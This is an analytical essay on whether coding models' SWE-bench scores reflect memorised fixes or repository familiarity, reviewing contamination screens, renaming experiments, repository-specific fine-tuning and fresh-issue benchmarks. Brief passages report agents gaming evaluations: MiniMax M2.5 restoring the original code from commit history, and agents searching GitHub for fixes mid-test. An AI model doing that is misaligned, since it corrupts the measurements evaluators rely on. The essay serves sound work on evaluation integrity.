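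Even if the lead changes only slightly, it may have been much larger on the removed issues. Suppose the screen removed 15% of Verified and the lead fell by the full 3.5 points, from 13.1 to 9.6. The lead on the removed issues would then have been about 33 points, and memory may well have contributed to a gap that large. As the screen becomes less strict and suspicious issues return, the two older models' scores fall while Mythos Preview's stays about the same. Anthropic accepts that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder issues.

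But this screen would lower a strong model's score even if no model had memorised anything. A patch that closely resembles the gold patch usually passes the tests, so the screen removes more successes than failures. BenchChecker avoids this problem because it doesn't use the model's answer. The bias probably works against Mythos Preview, which kept its lead anyway, so it is reassuring for Anthropic's claim.

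The memorised patches that the screen misses are more worrying, because the auditor is itself a Claude model and may label a solution obvious after learning the same solution in training. Running the auditor on fresh issues would show how often it flags a patch that a model had worked out, but estimating how often it misses a memorised patch would require a model whose training data is known. The result also measures only one model's lead over another and doesn't show how well either would do on new issues.

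Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, report that Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe a similar screen on the same three benchmarks, with the flagged issues left out of the headline scores. A screen like this can't do much to explain the latest gains on Verified. According to figures R&D World collected, Mythos 5 scored 95.5%, 1.6 points (eight issues) above Mythos Preview. If a screen removes 40 to 75 of the 500 issues, a few mistaken flags could change a difference that small.

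### Where similarity goes wrong

SWE Atlas is a set of tasks in answering questions about code, writing tests and reorganising code. Raghavendra and colleagues used a simpler check than Anthropic's on the tasks that have a reference patch. They measured what they call Jaccard similarity between each successful patch and the reference:

> Jaccard similarity = added lines that appear in both patches ÷ added lines that appear in either patch

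On the code-reorganisation tasks, average similarity to the reference was 0.51 for Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. The researchers say that the models share a third to a half of their lines with the reference, and conclude that the models wrote their solutions independently. But "a third to a half" understates the overlap. Two 100-line patches with 67 lines in common contain 133 distinct lines, so their similarity is 67 ÷ 133, or 0.50. If the patches are about equally long, Opus 4.6 therefore shares about two-thirds of its lines with the reference and GPT-5.4 about half.

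Some of that overlap must come from the instructions, because 64% of these tasks specify the interface the new code must provide. An average of 0.51 could also include a few near-copies among many original patches. The averages on the test-writing tasks were only 0.08 to 0.11, but there are so many ways to write a test that we would expect low figures even from a model that had seen the reference. The researchers set no threshold and didn't rescore the models, so their check can't show whether memory raised the scores. They present it only as a sign that models aren't simply reproducing solutions.

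Similarity to the gold patch can mislead in either direction, as the fix for astropy-12907 shows. The old code makes a grid of zeros and should then copy a smaller grid, `right`, into the bottom of it, but it fills that space with ones. A programmer who finds the mistake will probably change `1` to `right`, which gives the gold patch without any memory of it. A model that remembers the mistake could instead stack rows of zeros on top of `right`. That produces the same grid, but the new line differs from the one in the gold patch, so the Jaccard similarity is zero.

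For this reason, Wu and colleagues chose not to rely on similarity to the model's patch. They add that agents make the problem worse, because an agent may edit and test its code many times before finishing, so it could start from a remembered idea and end with a patch that looks nothing like the original.

When the agent writes each line can reveal more than the finished patch does. *SaltBench* (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 15 Verified tasks, and it resolved 13. Six of the 13 patches scored above the paper's similarity threshold of 0.80, which counted as indeterminate under a rule set in advance. The clearer evidence came from the two tasks that the model failed. On both, it wrote lines from the accepted fix before it had opened anything that could have shown them. A screen that examines only successful patches would have missed this, though the apparent memory didn't raise the model's score.

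A close match can also come from looking up the answer during the test. Raghavendra and colleagues checked for this and found searches for GitHub files in 4 of 210 trials, all of which failed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revision that repaired or retired 480 of Pro's 731 tasks, uses a test procedure that prevents such searches.

### Popularity as a measure of exposure

None of these filters can show whether a model benefits more in repositories it has seen more often. Researchers sometimes use GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, as a rough measure of exposure.

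*The Recall Trap* compared two ways of choosing 12 pieces of code to show a model. Allowing several pieces from the same file, rather than one per file, raised GPT-5.6's resolve rate on Verified by 7.6 points. The correlation between a repository's stars and its gain was only about 0.12. Astropy, with about 4,000 stars, gained 9 points, while scikit-learn, with about 60,000, gained 10. If the extra code from the same file helped the model recall the fix, the gain might be larger in more popular projects.

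This correlation involves the gain from showing the code differently, not the resolve rate, so it doesn't show that models do equally well on popular and less popular projects. It is also based on 12 repositories, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.65.

Stars are a weak measure of exposure, partly because all 12 projects are popular. A star count also doesn't show how many copies of a project are in a training set, and a model developer may leave out even a very popular project because of its licence. Stars are counted per repository, so they can't distinguish a famous bug from an obscure one in the same project.

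The share of hits in BenchChecker's first stage would be a more direct measure, because it comes from the model under test. A tester could check whether models resolve more fresh issues in repositories where they score more hits. But predictable code would raise both the share of hits and the resolve rate, so the tester would first have to measure how often a model that had never seen the repository scores a hit.

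## Renaming and rewriting the repository

A tester can also keep every benchmark issue but rename and rewrite parts of the repository, so that it no longer matches what a model has memorised. If the program still behaves the same way and has to pass the same tests, a model that works from the code should do about as well as before, while one that relies on remembered names and paths should do worse.

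The most thorough version of this test for SWE-bench is SchrodingerRepo, which Chen and colleagues built alongside their piece-by-piece recall test. It can disguise a repository differently for every run, so training on one version would help less with the next.

### Four levels of disguise

At Level 1, one language model paraphrases the issue, reorders it and drops details that don't affect the task. A second model checks that nothing necessary is missing, and a human engineer reviews the result.

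Level 2 renames the repository's own files, modules, classes and functions. The software splits each name into parts and replaces each part consistently. In Django, `QuerySet`, the class that represents a database query, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and other names that contain `Query` can use `Ledger` too. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same. The files on disk don't change, because a translation program shows the model the new names and converts them back to the old ones in the model's commands.

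Level 3 randomly reorders the functions, classes and methods within a file, using only orders that still work. For example, a class must come before any class that extends it.

At level 4, a language model rewrites the code around the future fix so that it looks different but keeps the same behaviour, including the bug. To save computing time, Chen and colleagues applied levels 3 and 4 only to the files or code that the gold patch changes.

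For these two levels, they kept an altered repository only if the benchmark's pass-to-pass tests still passed and its fail-to-pass tests still failed. Human reviewers also compared 100 random issues per level with the originals. These checks are good evidence that the task is still the same, but they can't show that the new version is as easy to work with.

### Results on SWE-bench Verified

Chen and colleagues ran each model on three disguised versions of every issue and averaged the results. The table gives resolve rates:

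| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names changed | Definitions reordered | Code near the fix rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 issues) | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

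All four levels together lowered the models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming alone lowered them by 6.0 to 7.4 points, more than any other single level. For DeepSeek, adding the other three levels caused no further drop. All four models score far below the 96–97% that the best models reach in Vals AI's ranking, so we don't know how much renaming would lower the current leaders' scores.

Gemini's score dropped the most, but Chen and colleagues tested it only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of recall. Gemini lost about a quarter of its original score, as did GPT-5.4-mini on all 500 issues, so the results don't show that the disguise lowers scores more where recall is stronger. Testing Gemini on the other 200 issues would have checked this directly.

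Rewording the issue lowered scores by at most 2 points. *XYEval* (2026), a study of how coding agents respond to bad advice, found a similarly small effect. When a language model took the Verified issue texts apart and reassembled them, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 77.2% to 76.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 78.0% to 77.2%. The models evidently don't need the exact wording, but this is weak evidence about memory, because a reworded issue still describes the same bug in the same project.

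Adding a misleading suggestion to the original text had a larger effect, lowering the two Gemini models' scores by 8.4 and 5.6 points. A model that had firmly memorised the accepted fix should be able to produce it despite the suggestion, so on some issues these models had probably memorised the fix only weakly or not at all.

Disguising the repository also made the models take more actions. GPT-5.4-mini went from about 11 actions per issue to 20, and DeepSeek from 46 to 100. Chen and colleagues found that 81.6% of GPT-5.4-mini's extra actions and 83.6% of DeepSeek's were used to explore the repository rather than to edit or test.

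One example is django-11999, in which Django overwrites a display method the user has defined. In the original repository, the agent searched for a name pattern from the issue and found the right file immediately. In the disguised one, it listed directories, searched the tests and read the surrounding code before settling on the location. It took 217 actions instead of 37 but submitted the same patch.

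A model can therefore make up for lost memory by searching. DeepSeek explored the most and lost the fewest points. The drop in resolve rate reflects only the help from memory that a model failed to replace within the 250-action limit, so a model that searches thoroughly could remember a lot and still lose very little.

### The control on fresh issues

A disguised repository might be harder to work with, whatever the model remembers. *RepoMirage* shows how large that effect could be. It renames the file that needs fixing, places flawed near-copies beside it, routes imports through four extra files and moves constants into separate data files. The average resolve rate of eight models on Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%. The changes are meant to make models read more of the repository, and a programmer new to the project would struggle with them too. Without a comparison on fresh issues, we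 can learn almost nothing about memory from the 17-point drop.

Chen and colleagues ran such a comparison on 110 issues from the March 2026 batch of SWE-rebench (2026), all created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model resolved 19 issues (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. If the disguise made code harder to repair in general, the model's score should have fallen here too. Chen and colleagues conclude that the drop on Verified came from losing familiar cues.

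But a model that resolves only 19 issues can't lose many. On Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its original score. The same proportion here would be four or five issues, or about 4 points. Two runs rarely solve exactly the same issues. If five had dropped out and five others had replaced them, the margin of error would be about 5.6 points either way, so an effect of several points is still possible. Chen and colleagues also ran this control on only one model.

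The number of actions is more informative because it includes failed attempts. The disguise raised it by 76% on Verified but by only 8% on the fresh issues (from 15.82 to 17.11). Even without the disguise, GPT-5.4-mini explored more on the fresh issues than on Verified, which we would expect if it knew those repositories less well than Django or SymPy.

The control's main weakness is that it changes the repositories as well as the age of the issues. SWE-rebench's February 2026 batch has 57 problems from 46 repositories, so most of the problems must come from outside SWE-bench's 12 projects, although an earlier batch did include a SymPy issue. The control is close to Set D (fresh issues from other repositories seen in training). The model may have kept its score because it had no remembered fixes to lose, or because it knew little about these projects to begin with.

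Chen and colleagues add that the extra effort on fresh issues was greater in popular, long-established repositories. GPT-5.4-mini can't have memorised the fixes for these issues, so the difference suggests repository-level bias. But popular projects also tend to be larger, and a large repository with unhelpful names takes longer to search.

The tests may also differ between the two sets. Disguising a project changes its naming conventions, so a model is less likely to guess a name that the tests require but the issue omits, such as pylint's `get_annotation`. SWE-rebench has supplied such names for some of its tasks since February 2026, so a model might avoid this problem on the fresh issues.

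### What a drop can mean

Renaming Django removes words that might trigger recall of a particular issue, but it also makes the model's general knowledge of Django harder to use and takes away the help that good names give any reader. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), a study of disguised code, cites earlier research showing that meaningful names reduce a programmer's mental effort and poor ones increase it. Renaming Django `LedgerSuite` may be worse than using a neutral name, since `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting rather than database queries.

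*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's knowledge of a library can depend heavily on the library's names, even when there is no benchmark issue to recall. The researchers asked models to update a program from version 1 to version 2 of Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, without letting them see any files. In 32 of 36 attempts, the models passed the same 53 of 79 tests. After they renamed Pydantic's functions and classes, 66 of 70 attempts passed the same 24 tests.

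An agent in a normal SWE-bench run can look up information it can no longer recall. In a related experiment with invented libraries, Mohammadi and colleagues found that no model completed the task from memory in 154 attempts. When the prompt included the rules and source code, 299 of 300 attempts met at least 9 of the 12 requirements. This is consistent with the extra exploration in SchrodingerRepo, where the models had to find the information themselves.

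Familiarity can also hurt performance in a renamed repository. When Mohammadi and colleagues renamed ten of Pydantic's symbols, models used the new name correctly for only 18% of them and mixed old and new names for 35%. If something similar happens in a renamed Django, confusion between the two sets of names will cause part of the drop in score, so the drop will overstate how much familiarity helped in the original.

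These mistakes could be useful evidence. A tester could count how often a model writes an original name that doesn't appear in the disguised repository. If the name was in the code before the fix, the model has probably recognised the project. If the name was introduced only by the gold patch and isn't easy to guess, the model may be recalling the fix.

*When Names Disappear* (2025) uses wrong answers in a similar way, on the simpler task of predicting a short program's output. Disguising the names lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 90.0% to 69.3% in one version of the test. The researchers also changed the programs' inputs and counted how often a model gave the output for the old input. Such answers became much rarer when the names were disguised, often falling to zero, which suggests that the names had helped the models retrieve memorised answers. A SWE-bench version could alter a bug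 so that the accepted fix no longer works, then check whether a model still writes that fix.

### Using renaming to separate the two effects

To tell remembered fixes from familiarity with the repository, a tester should apply the same renaming to fresh issues from the benchmark's own repositories (Set B). Applying it to fresh issues from held-out repositories (Set E) would show how much renaming hurts a model that has never seen the code.

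> instance effect = drop on published benchmark issues (A) − drop on fresh issues from the same repositories (B)
>
> repository effect = drop on fresh issues from the benchmark's repositories (B) − drop on fresh issues from held-out repositories (E)

Suppose renaming lowers a model's score by 12 points on A, 6 on B and 2 on E. Remembered fixes would account for 6 of the 12 points, familiarity with the repositories for 4, and the loss of helpful names for 2. Recall of the benchmark issues would be the best explanation for the whole drop on A if the model lost nothing on B, and would explain none of it if the model also lost 12 points on B.

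The calculation assumes that the three sets are similar in difficulty and that good names matter about equally in all of them. It also misses any memory that survives the renaming. A model might still benefit from recognising Django by its structure or a bug by its symptoms. A simple check would be to ask the model to identify the disguised project. None of the studies in this section has compared A, B and E in this way.

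### Smaller rewrites and a control with newer bugs

In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made milder changes to 54 issues, 28 from Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro. They renamed local variables, swapped the branches of conditions and inserted code that never runs, but kept the repository's paths and class names. They ran each agent 20 times on the original and once on each of 20 rewritten versions, which makes it easier to tell a real effect from chance.

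Resolve rates fell in 13 of 16 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. Six drops were statistically significant, and the largest was 6.7 points. The average drop was 1.25 points on Verified and 1.88 on Pro with one agent program, and 1.65 and 3.65 with the other. If remembered fixes were the main cause, we would expect larger drops on Verified than on Pro, because OpenAI found much more contamination in Verified.

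Added difficulty explains at least some of these failures. In one Pro task, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from the issue and was misled by unused strings that Mahmud and colleagues had planted in the code. In another, MiniMax M2.5 found the rewrite in the commit history and undid it before finishing its patch. A tester therefore needs to hide the changes from the history too, or some models will restore the original code and be tested on that instead.

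The closest parallel to the SWE-bench control is a Java study, *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), which renamed and restructured faulty functions from Defects4J, a widely used collection of older bugs. All seven models did worse on the rewritten functions, by 4.0 to 16.0 points. The study then tested three of the models on GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from January to October 2023. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.3 points and GPT-4o gained 1.8, while GPT-4o-mini lost 8.7, a drop that was not statistically significant.

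This looks like the pattern that memory would produce, but the newer bugs could have been in the three models' training data, because their training cutoffs were in October and November 2023. The comparison also includes only 15 to 37 newer bugs per model, because De Koning and colleagues counted only bugs the model had fixed at least once in ten attempts on the original code.

That selection rule also exaggerates the drops. If a model had a 5% chance of fixing each bug on every attempt, in both the original and the rewritten code, its success rate on the bugs it happened to fix at least once would average 12.5% on the original and 5% on the rewritten version. This effect could explain most of StarCoder2's fall from 13.9% to 6.1%, but very little of Claude 3.7's fall from 77.3% to 72.4%.

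De Koning and colleagues also measured how predictable the original file was to each of the four open models. Within the more predictable half of the files, the drop tended to be larger the more predictable the file was. They interpret this as evidence of leaked benchmark data. However, they measured the whole file containing the bug, so the result could equally reflect familiarity with the project's code.

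Renaming by itself rarely lowered scores in the Java study, although it caused the largest drop in SchrodingerRepo. This is probably because De Koning and colleagues gave the models the faulty function, so the models didn't have to search for it. The Java study also changed far fewer names than SchrodingerRepo did. If familiar names help mainly with finding code, a test that supplies the right function will miss much of the advantage of knowing a repository.

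## Training a model on one repository and testing it there

Researchers can fine-tune a model on one repository, training it further on a small set of examples, and then check whether it fixes more bugs there than before. Because the researchers choose the examples, these experiments are the most direct evidence that exposure to a repository can raise scores.

### Artificial bugs in SymPy

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made training tasks by breaking working code. They created 1,276 bugs in a version of SymPy from just before January 2022, using automatic edits such as deleting a loop or changing an operator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then tried to fix the bugs, and the researchers trained a model on 700 of its attempts, each a full record of commands, outputs and edits. They tested the model on the 22 SymPy issues in SWE-bench Verified that they date to after the start of 2022.

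| Model | Score without SymPy practice | Score with SymPy practice |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, trained on 700 attempts | 13.6% (attempts from 100 other repositories) | 21.2% (all from SymPy) |
| 32 billion parameters, already trained on about 5,000 attempts | 33.3% | 42.4% (after 700 more, all from SymPy) |

Yang and colleagues report only slight losses in general performance. But each gain is about two issues out of 22, which could easily be luck.

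The first comparison is fairer because both models trained on 700 attempts. In the second, the specialist trained on 700 more than the other model, so some of its gain may come from extra training of any kind. In the first comparison, the model trained only on SymPy did better on SymPy, which goes against a wider trend in the same study. With the number of attempts fixed at 700, models did better on the benchmark as a whole when the attempts came from more repositories.

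### Django, SymPy and Sphinx

SERA, the cheap training method from Shen and colleagues, provides a larger test. They gave a teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, a randomly chosen function and a vague complaint about it, and let it make some change to the code. The teacher then described its change in the style of a pull request and tried to reproduce it from that description alone. For each repository, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 of the teacher's attempts, 5,000 at making an initial change and 3,000 at reproducing one.

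They compared the specialists with the teacher, which is more than three times their size. For Django and SymPy, they also report a general model, which started from the same base model and trained on 10,000 attempts from other repositories. The table gives average resolve rates over three runs, with standard deviations:

| Repository | Issues | Specialist, best filter | Specialist, no filter | General model | Teacher |
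|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django | 231 | 52.2% ± 1.6 | 49.9% ± 1.6 | 45.6% ± 0.9 | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| SymPy | 75 | 51.1% ± 1.5 | 46.7% ± 2.7 | 48.9% ± 0.8 | 48.9% ± 3.1 |
| Sphinx (a documentation tool) | 44 | 37.1% ± 7.0 | 32.3% ± 1.9 | – | 43.5% ± 0.6 |

The headline scores are in the "best filter" column. Shen and colleagues tried dropping attempts with long edits or long outputs, and for each repository they reported the filter that scored highest on the test issues, which favours the specialists. Without a filter, the Django specialist still beats the general model by 4.3 points, or about ten issues, but the SymPy specialist falls 2.2 points behind. The standard deviations cover only repeated runs on the same issues, so they understate how much the results might change with a different set of Django bugs.

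The smaller specialists matched the teacher only when each attempt had to fit into about 32,000 tokens. With twice that limit, the teacher led by 2 points on Django and 8 on SymPy. Shen and colleagues attribute this gap to training the specialists on short attempts. The teacher may also have used the extra tokens to search for information the specialists had already learned. Shen and colleagues report no results for a general model on these repositories at the higher limit, so it is unclear whether the specialists would have kept their lead over it.

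The Django result is more convincing because the score depends on how much of the training data comes from Django. Shen and colleagues trained models on mixtures in which Django supplied none, a quarter, three-quarters or all of the attempts. Their fitted curves level off at higher scores as Django's share increases. The model trained only on Django data reached the teacher's 51.2% after about 8,000 attempts, while the one trained only on general data had not reached it after 16,000. At 1,500 attempts, the all-Django and three-quarters-Django mixtures were already significantly better than general data.

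### Whether the training code contained the fixes

Shen and colleagues say that their training data contain no information about the benchmark's issues or solutions. This is doubtful because, for each repository, they generated attempts from five equally spaced versions between the earliest and latest that SWE-bench Verified uses, and later versions usually keep the earlier fixes.

For a Django issue from early in the period, most of the training versions would therefore include the corrected code. The teacher reads files as it works, so some corrected functions probably appear in the recorded attempts. The specialist's gain on Django could come from both repository-level bias and instance-specific memorisation. The rising curve could also reflect both, because adding Django data would give the fixes more chances to appear in training.

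How often this happened is still unknown. Shen and colleagues have released the attempts, so someone could search them for the corrected lines and rescore the specialists on only the issues whose fixes never appear there.

### A stricter cut-off

In *SWE-Spot*, Peng, Saebo and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by training only on repository material from before the end of 2020 and testing only on later issues. For each repository, they fine-tuned a separate copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 examples from that repository. These specialist models resolved 19.3% of 231 issues from seven of the benchmark's repositories, compared with 14.9% for a control model trained on the same number of examples from other repositories.

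However, the control model was trained only to fix bugs, while the specialists were also trained to write reports on the code's design, fill in missing functions and write tests. When Peng and colleagues left out the test-writing exercises, the Django specialist's score fell from 24.3% to 16.1%, below the control model's 17.5%, although this version of the specialist also had 2,000 fewer training examples.

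Testing a specialist on somebody else's repository gives a better comparison, because all the specialists did the same kinds of exercise:

| Model | Django | matplotlib | SymPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control model | 17.5% | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Django specialist | 24.3% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Specialist in the repository tested | 24.3% | 19.8% | 25.8% |

Judging by the percentages, there were 118 issues from Django, 32 from matplotlib (a plotting library) and 22 from SymPy. On the 54 issues outside Django, the Django specialist resolved 5 on average and the specialists trained on the matching repositories resolved 12. The control model resolved about 8, so part of this gap comes from the Django specialist getting worse at other projects. Even so, some of what a model gained from practising on one repository did not carry over to others.

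For SWE-smith, Yang and colleagues report 22 SymPy test issues from after the start of 2022. Peng and colleagues give the same number, but their cut-off is a year earlier. One of the dates is wrong unless Verified has no SymPy issues from 2021. If SWE-smith's test issues began in 2021 but its code came from the end of that year, its training data could have included some of the fixes.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the Django specialist's advantage came only from knowing where to look, by telling each model which files and functions needed to change. The hint raised the control model's score to 19.2%, still about 5 points below the specialist's score without it, and didn't improve the specialist's score. So the specialist seems to have learned both where the code is and something about how to change it. It also took 23% fewer turns than the control model, much as models in SchrodingerRepo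 explored less when the repository kept its familiar names.

In all three studies, the teacher model may still have leaked information from later versions of the repository. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the example attempts for Peng and colleagues, had probably been trained on Django code from well after 2020 and could have used some of it in attempts on an older version. The student models had probably also seen later versions in their original training, and practice on a repository might make it easier for them to reproduce fixes they had partly memorised.

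### Practice and reading

The three studies together make it likely that training a model on a repository can help it with later issues there, even if the training tasks don't include the benchmark's own issues. Peng and colleagues' study is the best evidence because it has a strict cut-off and tests across repositories.

Most of a frontier model's knowledge of Django comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, including code, manuals and discussions. In these experiments, the model instead learned from thousands of worked examples in which a stronger model searched the repository, ran commands and edited files. Peng and colleagues also ran a pilot study closer to pretraining, in which they continued training on the plain source files. They report negligible improvement on agent tasks and suggest that the model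 learned to reproduce the code without learning how to work with it.

Pretraining on a repository may still help. The pilot used a small model, and real pretraining data may contain many copies of a popular project along with its bug reports and history. A company may also fine-tune its model on tasks from public repositories, which would make its training more like these experiments.

The size of the effect in a frontier model is unknown. The specialists had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and resolved at most about half of the issues. Peng and colleagues argue that large models can make up for missing knowledge by searching. If so, familiarity would raise their scores less. But a large model can also store more about each repository. Repeating the experiment on SWE-bench Verified with a current top-scoring model wouldn't help much, because its score is already close to 100%.

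### The missing experiment

Counterfactual memorisation compares training with and without an item. To separate the two explanations properly, researchers would need to do this for the repository and for the issues at the same time, which takes four versions of the same model. These resolve rates on the test issues are invented:

| | Issues and fixes left out | Issues and fixes included |
|---|---|---|
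| Rest of the repository left out | 40% | 50% |
| Rest of the repository included | 46% | 64% |

Here, the repository alone adds 6 points and the fixes alone add 10, but together they add 24. The other 8 points come from the combination:

> combined effect = both − repository only − fixes only + neither = 64 − 46 − 50 + 40 = 8 points

This could happen if a model makes better use of a remembered fix when it knows the surrounding code. The instance effect would then be 18 points in a familiar repository and 10 in an unfamiliar one, so no single number would describe it. Experiments that vary only whether the model has seen the fix, or only whether it knows the repository, can't detect this difference.

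Peng and colleagues come closest, but they cover only the left-hand column and only the fine-tuning stage. The Django specialist from Shen and colleagues belongs somewhere between the two cells in the bottom row. None of the three studies includes a model trained on the fixes but not on the rest of the repository.

The model trained on the repository without the fixes must see only code from before the first test fix. Each version of the model also needs the same amount and kind of training, with material from other projects making up any difference. Researchers could include the fixes for a random half of the issues and use the other half for comparison, so that differences in difficulty would tend to even out.

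Training exercises are easy to make. Yang and colleagues took 100 randomly chosen Django tasks from the full SWE-bench and had a language model undo their fixes in a different version of the code. This re-created 92 of the bugs, 84 of which broke exactly the same tests. Anyone who makes training tasks this way from a benchmark repository could therefore include the benchmark's own bugs by accident.

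The main difficulty is finding a model that hasn't already been trained on the repository. Shen and colleagues accept that Django, SymPy and Sphinx were probably in their base model's training data, so their experiment measured the effect of more exposure rather than first exposure. A company could avoid this problem by using a large private codebase. At SERA's estimated $1,300 per repository, four versions would cost about $5,200, though a reliable result would need several runs of each.

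### Leaving out the benchmark's repositories

Some developers keep the benchmark's repositories out of their fine-tuning data, so that training on them can't raise the score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports excluding every software-engineering example that came from a repository in SWE-bench Verified. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports removing samples related to Verified from its training data. Yang and colleagues say they left all 12 repositories out of their main collection, although their list of software licences includes Flask, which they used in a separate case study.

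*Arctic-SWE* (2026) explains why checking for individual issues isn't enough. Its training tasks come from three collections with incompatible task labels, so searching for the benchmark's labels would find nothing even if the same issues were there. A search by repository found one Flask task in each of two 7,500-task training sets and no tasks from Verified's other 11 projects. Neither Flask task was the Flask issue in Verified.

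A training set that excludes a repository can still include related projects. The SWE-smith collection contains Channels and Daphne, two add-ons from the Django project, and astroid, a library that pylint depends on. A model could learn some of Django's and pylint's conventions from these.

More importantly, these exclusions don't undo pretraining. If Django was in the base model's pretraining data, it is not a held-out repository, however carefully the developers filter the later data.

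The exclusions make it easier to interpret what fine-tuning adds. SWE-smith's main model rose from 6.8% to 40.2% on Verified after training almost entirely on other repositories. This 33-point gain is several times larger than any gain from specialising. Much of it may come from learning to use the agent's tools, and some from applying the base model's existing knowledge of Django.

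## Complete tasks from recent issues and held-out repositories

Anyone can give a finished large model new tasks, even without the means to retrain it, which few people have. The tester supplies the code, as in an ordinary SWE-bench run, but chooses issues or repositories that the model is less likely to have seen.

### Splitting code by project

Researchers who trained their own code models faced a similar problem before SWE-bench existed. If they split a dataset randomly by file, a model could be trained on some of a project's files and tested on others that shared function names and helper code. Splitting by project keeps all of a project's files in either the training set or the test set.

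*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data, compared familiar and unseen repositories using Py150, a set of 150,000 Python files from GitHub. A model trained to predict the next token got 75.4% of method and class names right in new files from repositories it had trained on, and 67.9% in repositories it had never seen. Its accuracy on all tokens fell from 74.5% to 69.6%.

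The model had not seen any of the test files, so the 7.5-point gap looks like repository-level bias rather than memory of particular files. We would also expect a larger gap for names, which vary more between projects than keywords and punctuation do. But the gap may be bigger than usual, because *WILDS* left out datasets in which changing the data source caused no significant drop in performance. The gap may also matter less in bug fixing, where a model can look up names it doesn't know.

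*WILDS* also describes a useful way to check whether unfamiliarity causes a gap, which is to train the model on the groups where it does badly and see if the gap closes. The gap did not close in a dataset of police stops in New York, probably because the records for some groups were noisier. Unfamiliar repositories could likewise be harder even for a model that had trained on them.

### New issues from the same projects

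In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) collected 548 issues that approximate Set B (fresh issues from the benchmark's repositories). The latest training cutoff among their models was October 2023, so they took issues from 1 November 2023 to 22 August 2024. They used 11 of SWE-bench's 12 projects, leaving out Django because it tracks its issues outside GitHub. They also removed issues whose text or comments revealed the solution.

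Their headline result is that GPT-4, running in an agent program called SWE-agent, fell from 12.47% on SWE-bench to 0.55% on the new issues. However, the first figure counts every patch that passed the tests, while the second counts only passing patches that the researchers also judged correct. The table separates the two:

| System | SWE-bench, passing patches | New issues, passing patches | New issues, patches judged correct |
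|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with GPT-4 | 12.47% | 3.6% or 5.8% | 0.55% |
| AutoCodeRover with GPT-4o | 18.83% | 7.7% or 8.4% | 3.83% |
| Simple retrieval with GPT-4 | 1.31% | 4.2% | 0.73% |
| Simple retrieval with GPT-3.5 | 0.17% | 3.6% | 0.55% |

Two cells have two values because the paper's totals don't match the sums of its categories. Under the usual SWE-bench rule, the two agents lost more than half of their scores, but the two simpler systems did much better on the new issues. GPT-3.5's 20-fold gain must come from tests that are easier to pass by accident rather than from better bug fixing, since 11 of its 20 passing patches changed different files or functions from the gold patch.

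A fairer comparison applies the same manual review to both sets. SWE-agent with GPT-4's score then drops from 3.97% (91 of 2,294 tasks) to 0.55% (3 of 548), too large a drop to be chance. Some of the drop may still come from the change in projects, because Django supplies 37% of the original tasks and none of the new ones.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, ran a larger test with a stronger model. Their benchmark, SWE-bench-Live, takes issues from popular Python repositories and uses a language model to install each project, so they can add new tasks every month. The first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories, all opened between January 2024 and April 2025. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on it and on SWE-bench Verified with identical settings:

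| Issues | Number | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 43.2% |
| Newer issues from 8 SWE-bench repositories | 216 | 23.0% |
| Newer issues from 85 other repositories | 1,103 | 18.9% |

The score falls by 20 points on newer issues from the benchmark's own repositories and by another 4 points on issues from other repositories. In the file-path test by Liang and colleagues, most of the drop also came with the newer issues.

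Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 4-point difference and suggest that agents may have overfitted to SWE-bench's repositories. The margin of error is about 6 points either way, so there may be no real difference. But the SWE-bench repositories in this sample are about three times as large as the others, and the agent generally did worse in larger repositories. Its advantage from knowing the SWE-bench repositories could therefore be more than 4 points.

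The 20-point drop is well beyond chance, but the two sets contain very different tasks. Django and SymPy supply 306 of Verified's 500 tasks and only 2 of the 216 newer issues, while matplotlib and pylint supply two-thirds of the newer ones. Fixes in SWE-bench-Live are also larger, with a median of two files edited, whereas more than 80% of Verified's fixes edit one. Claude resolved 48% of the SWE-bench-Live tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, but less than 10% of those whose fix changed three or more files.

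Matplotlib, pylint, Sphinx and xarray supply 210 of the 216 newer issues. The tester could remove much of this difference without running anything new by rescoring Verified on those four projects alone and comparing fixes of similar size.

### Scores on either side of a cutoff

Claude 3.7 could have trained on many of the 2024 fixes in SWE-bench-Live, since Prathifkumar and colleagues give its training cutoff as November 2024. If such exposure helped much, its resolve rate should fall on issues from 2025. But Zhang and colleagues found that the rate dipped slightly in the last quarter of 2024 and recovered in the first quarter of 2025.

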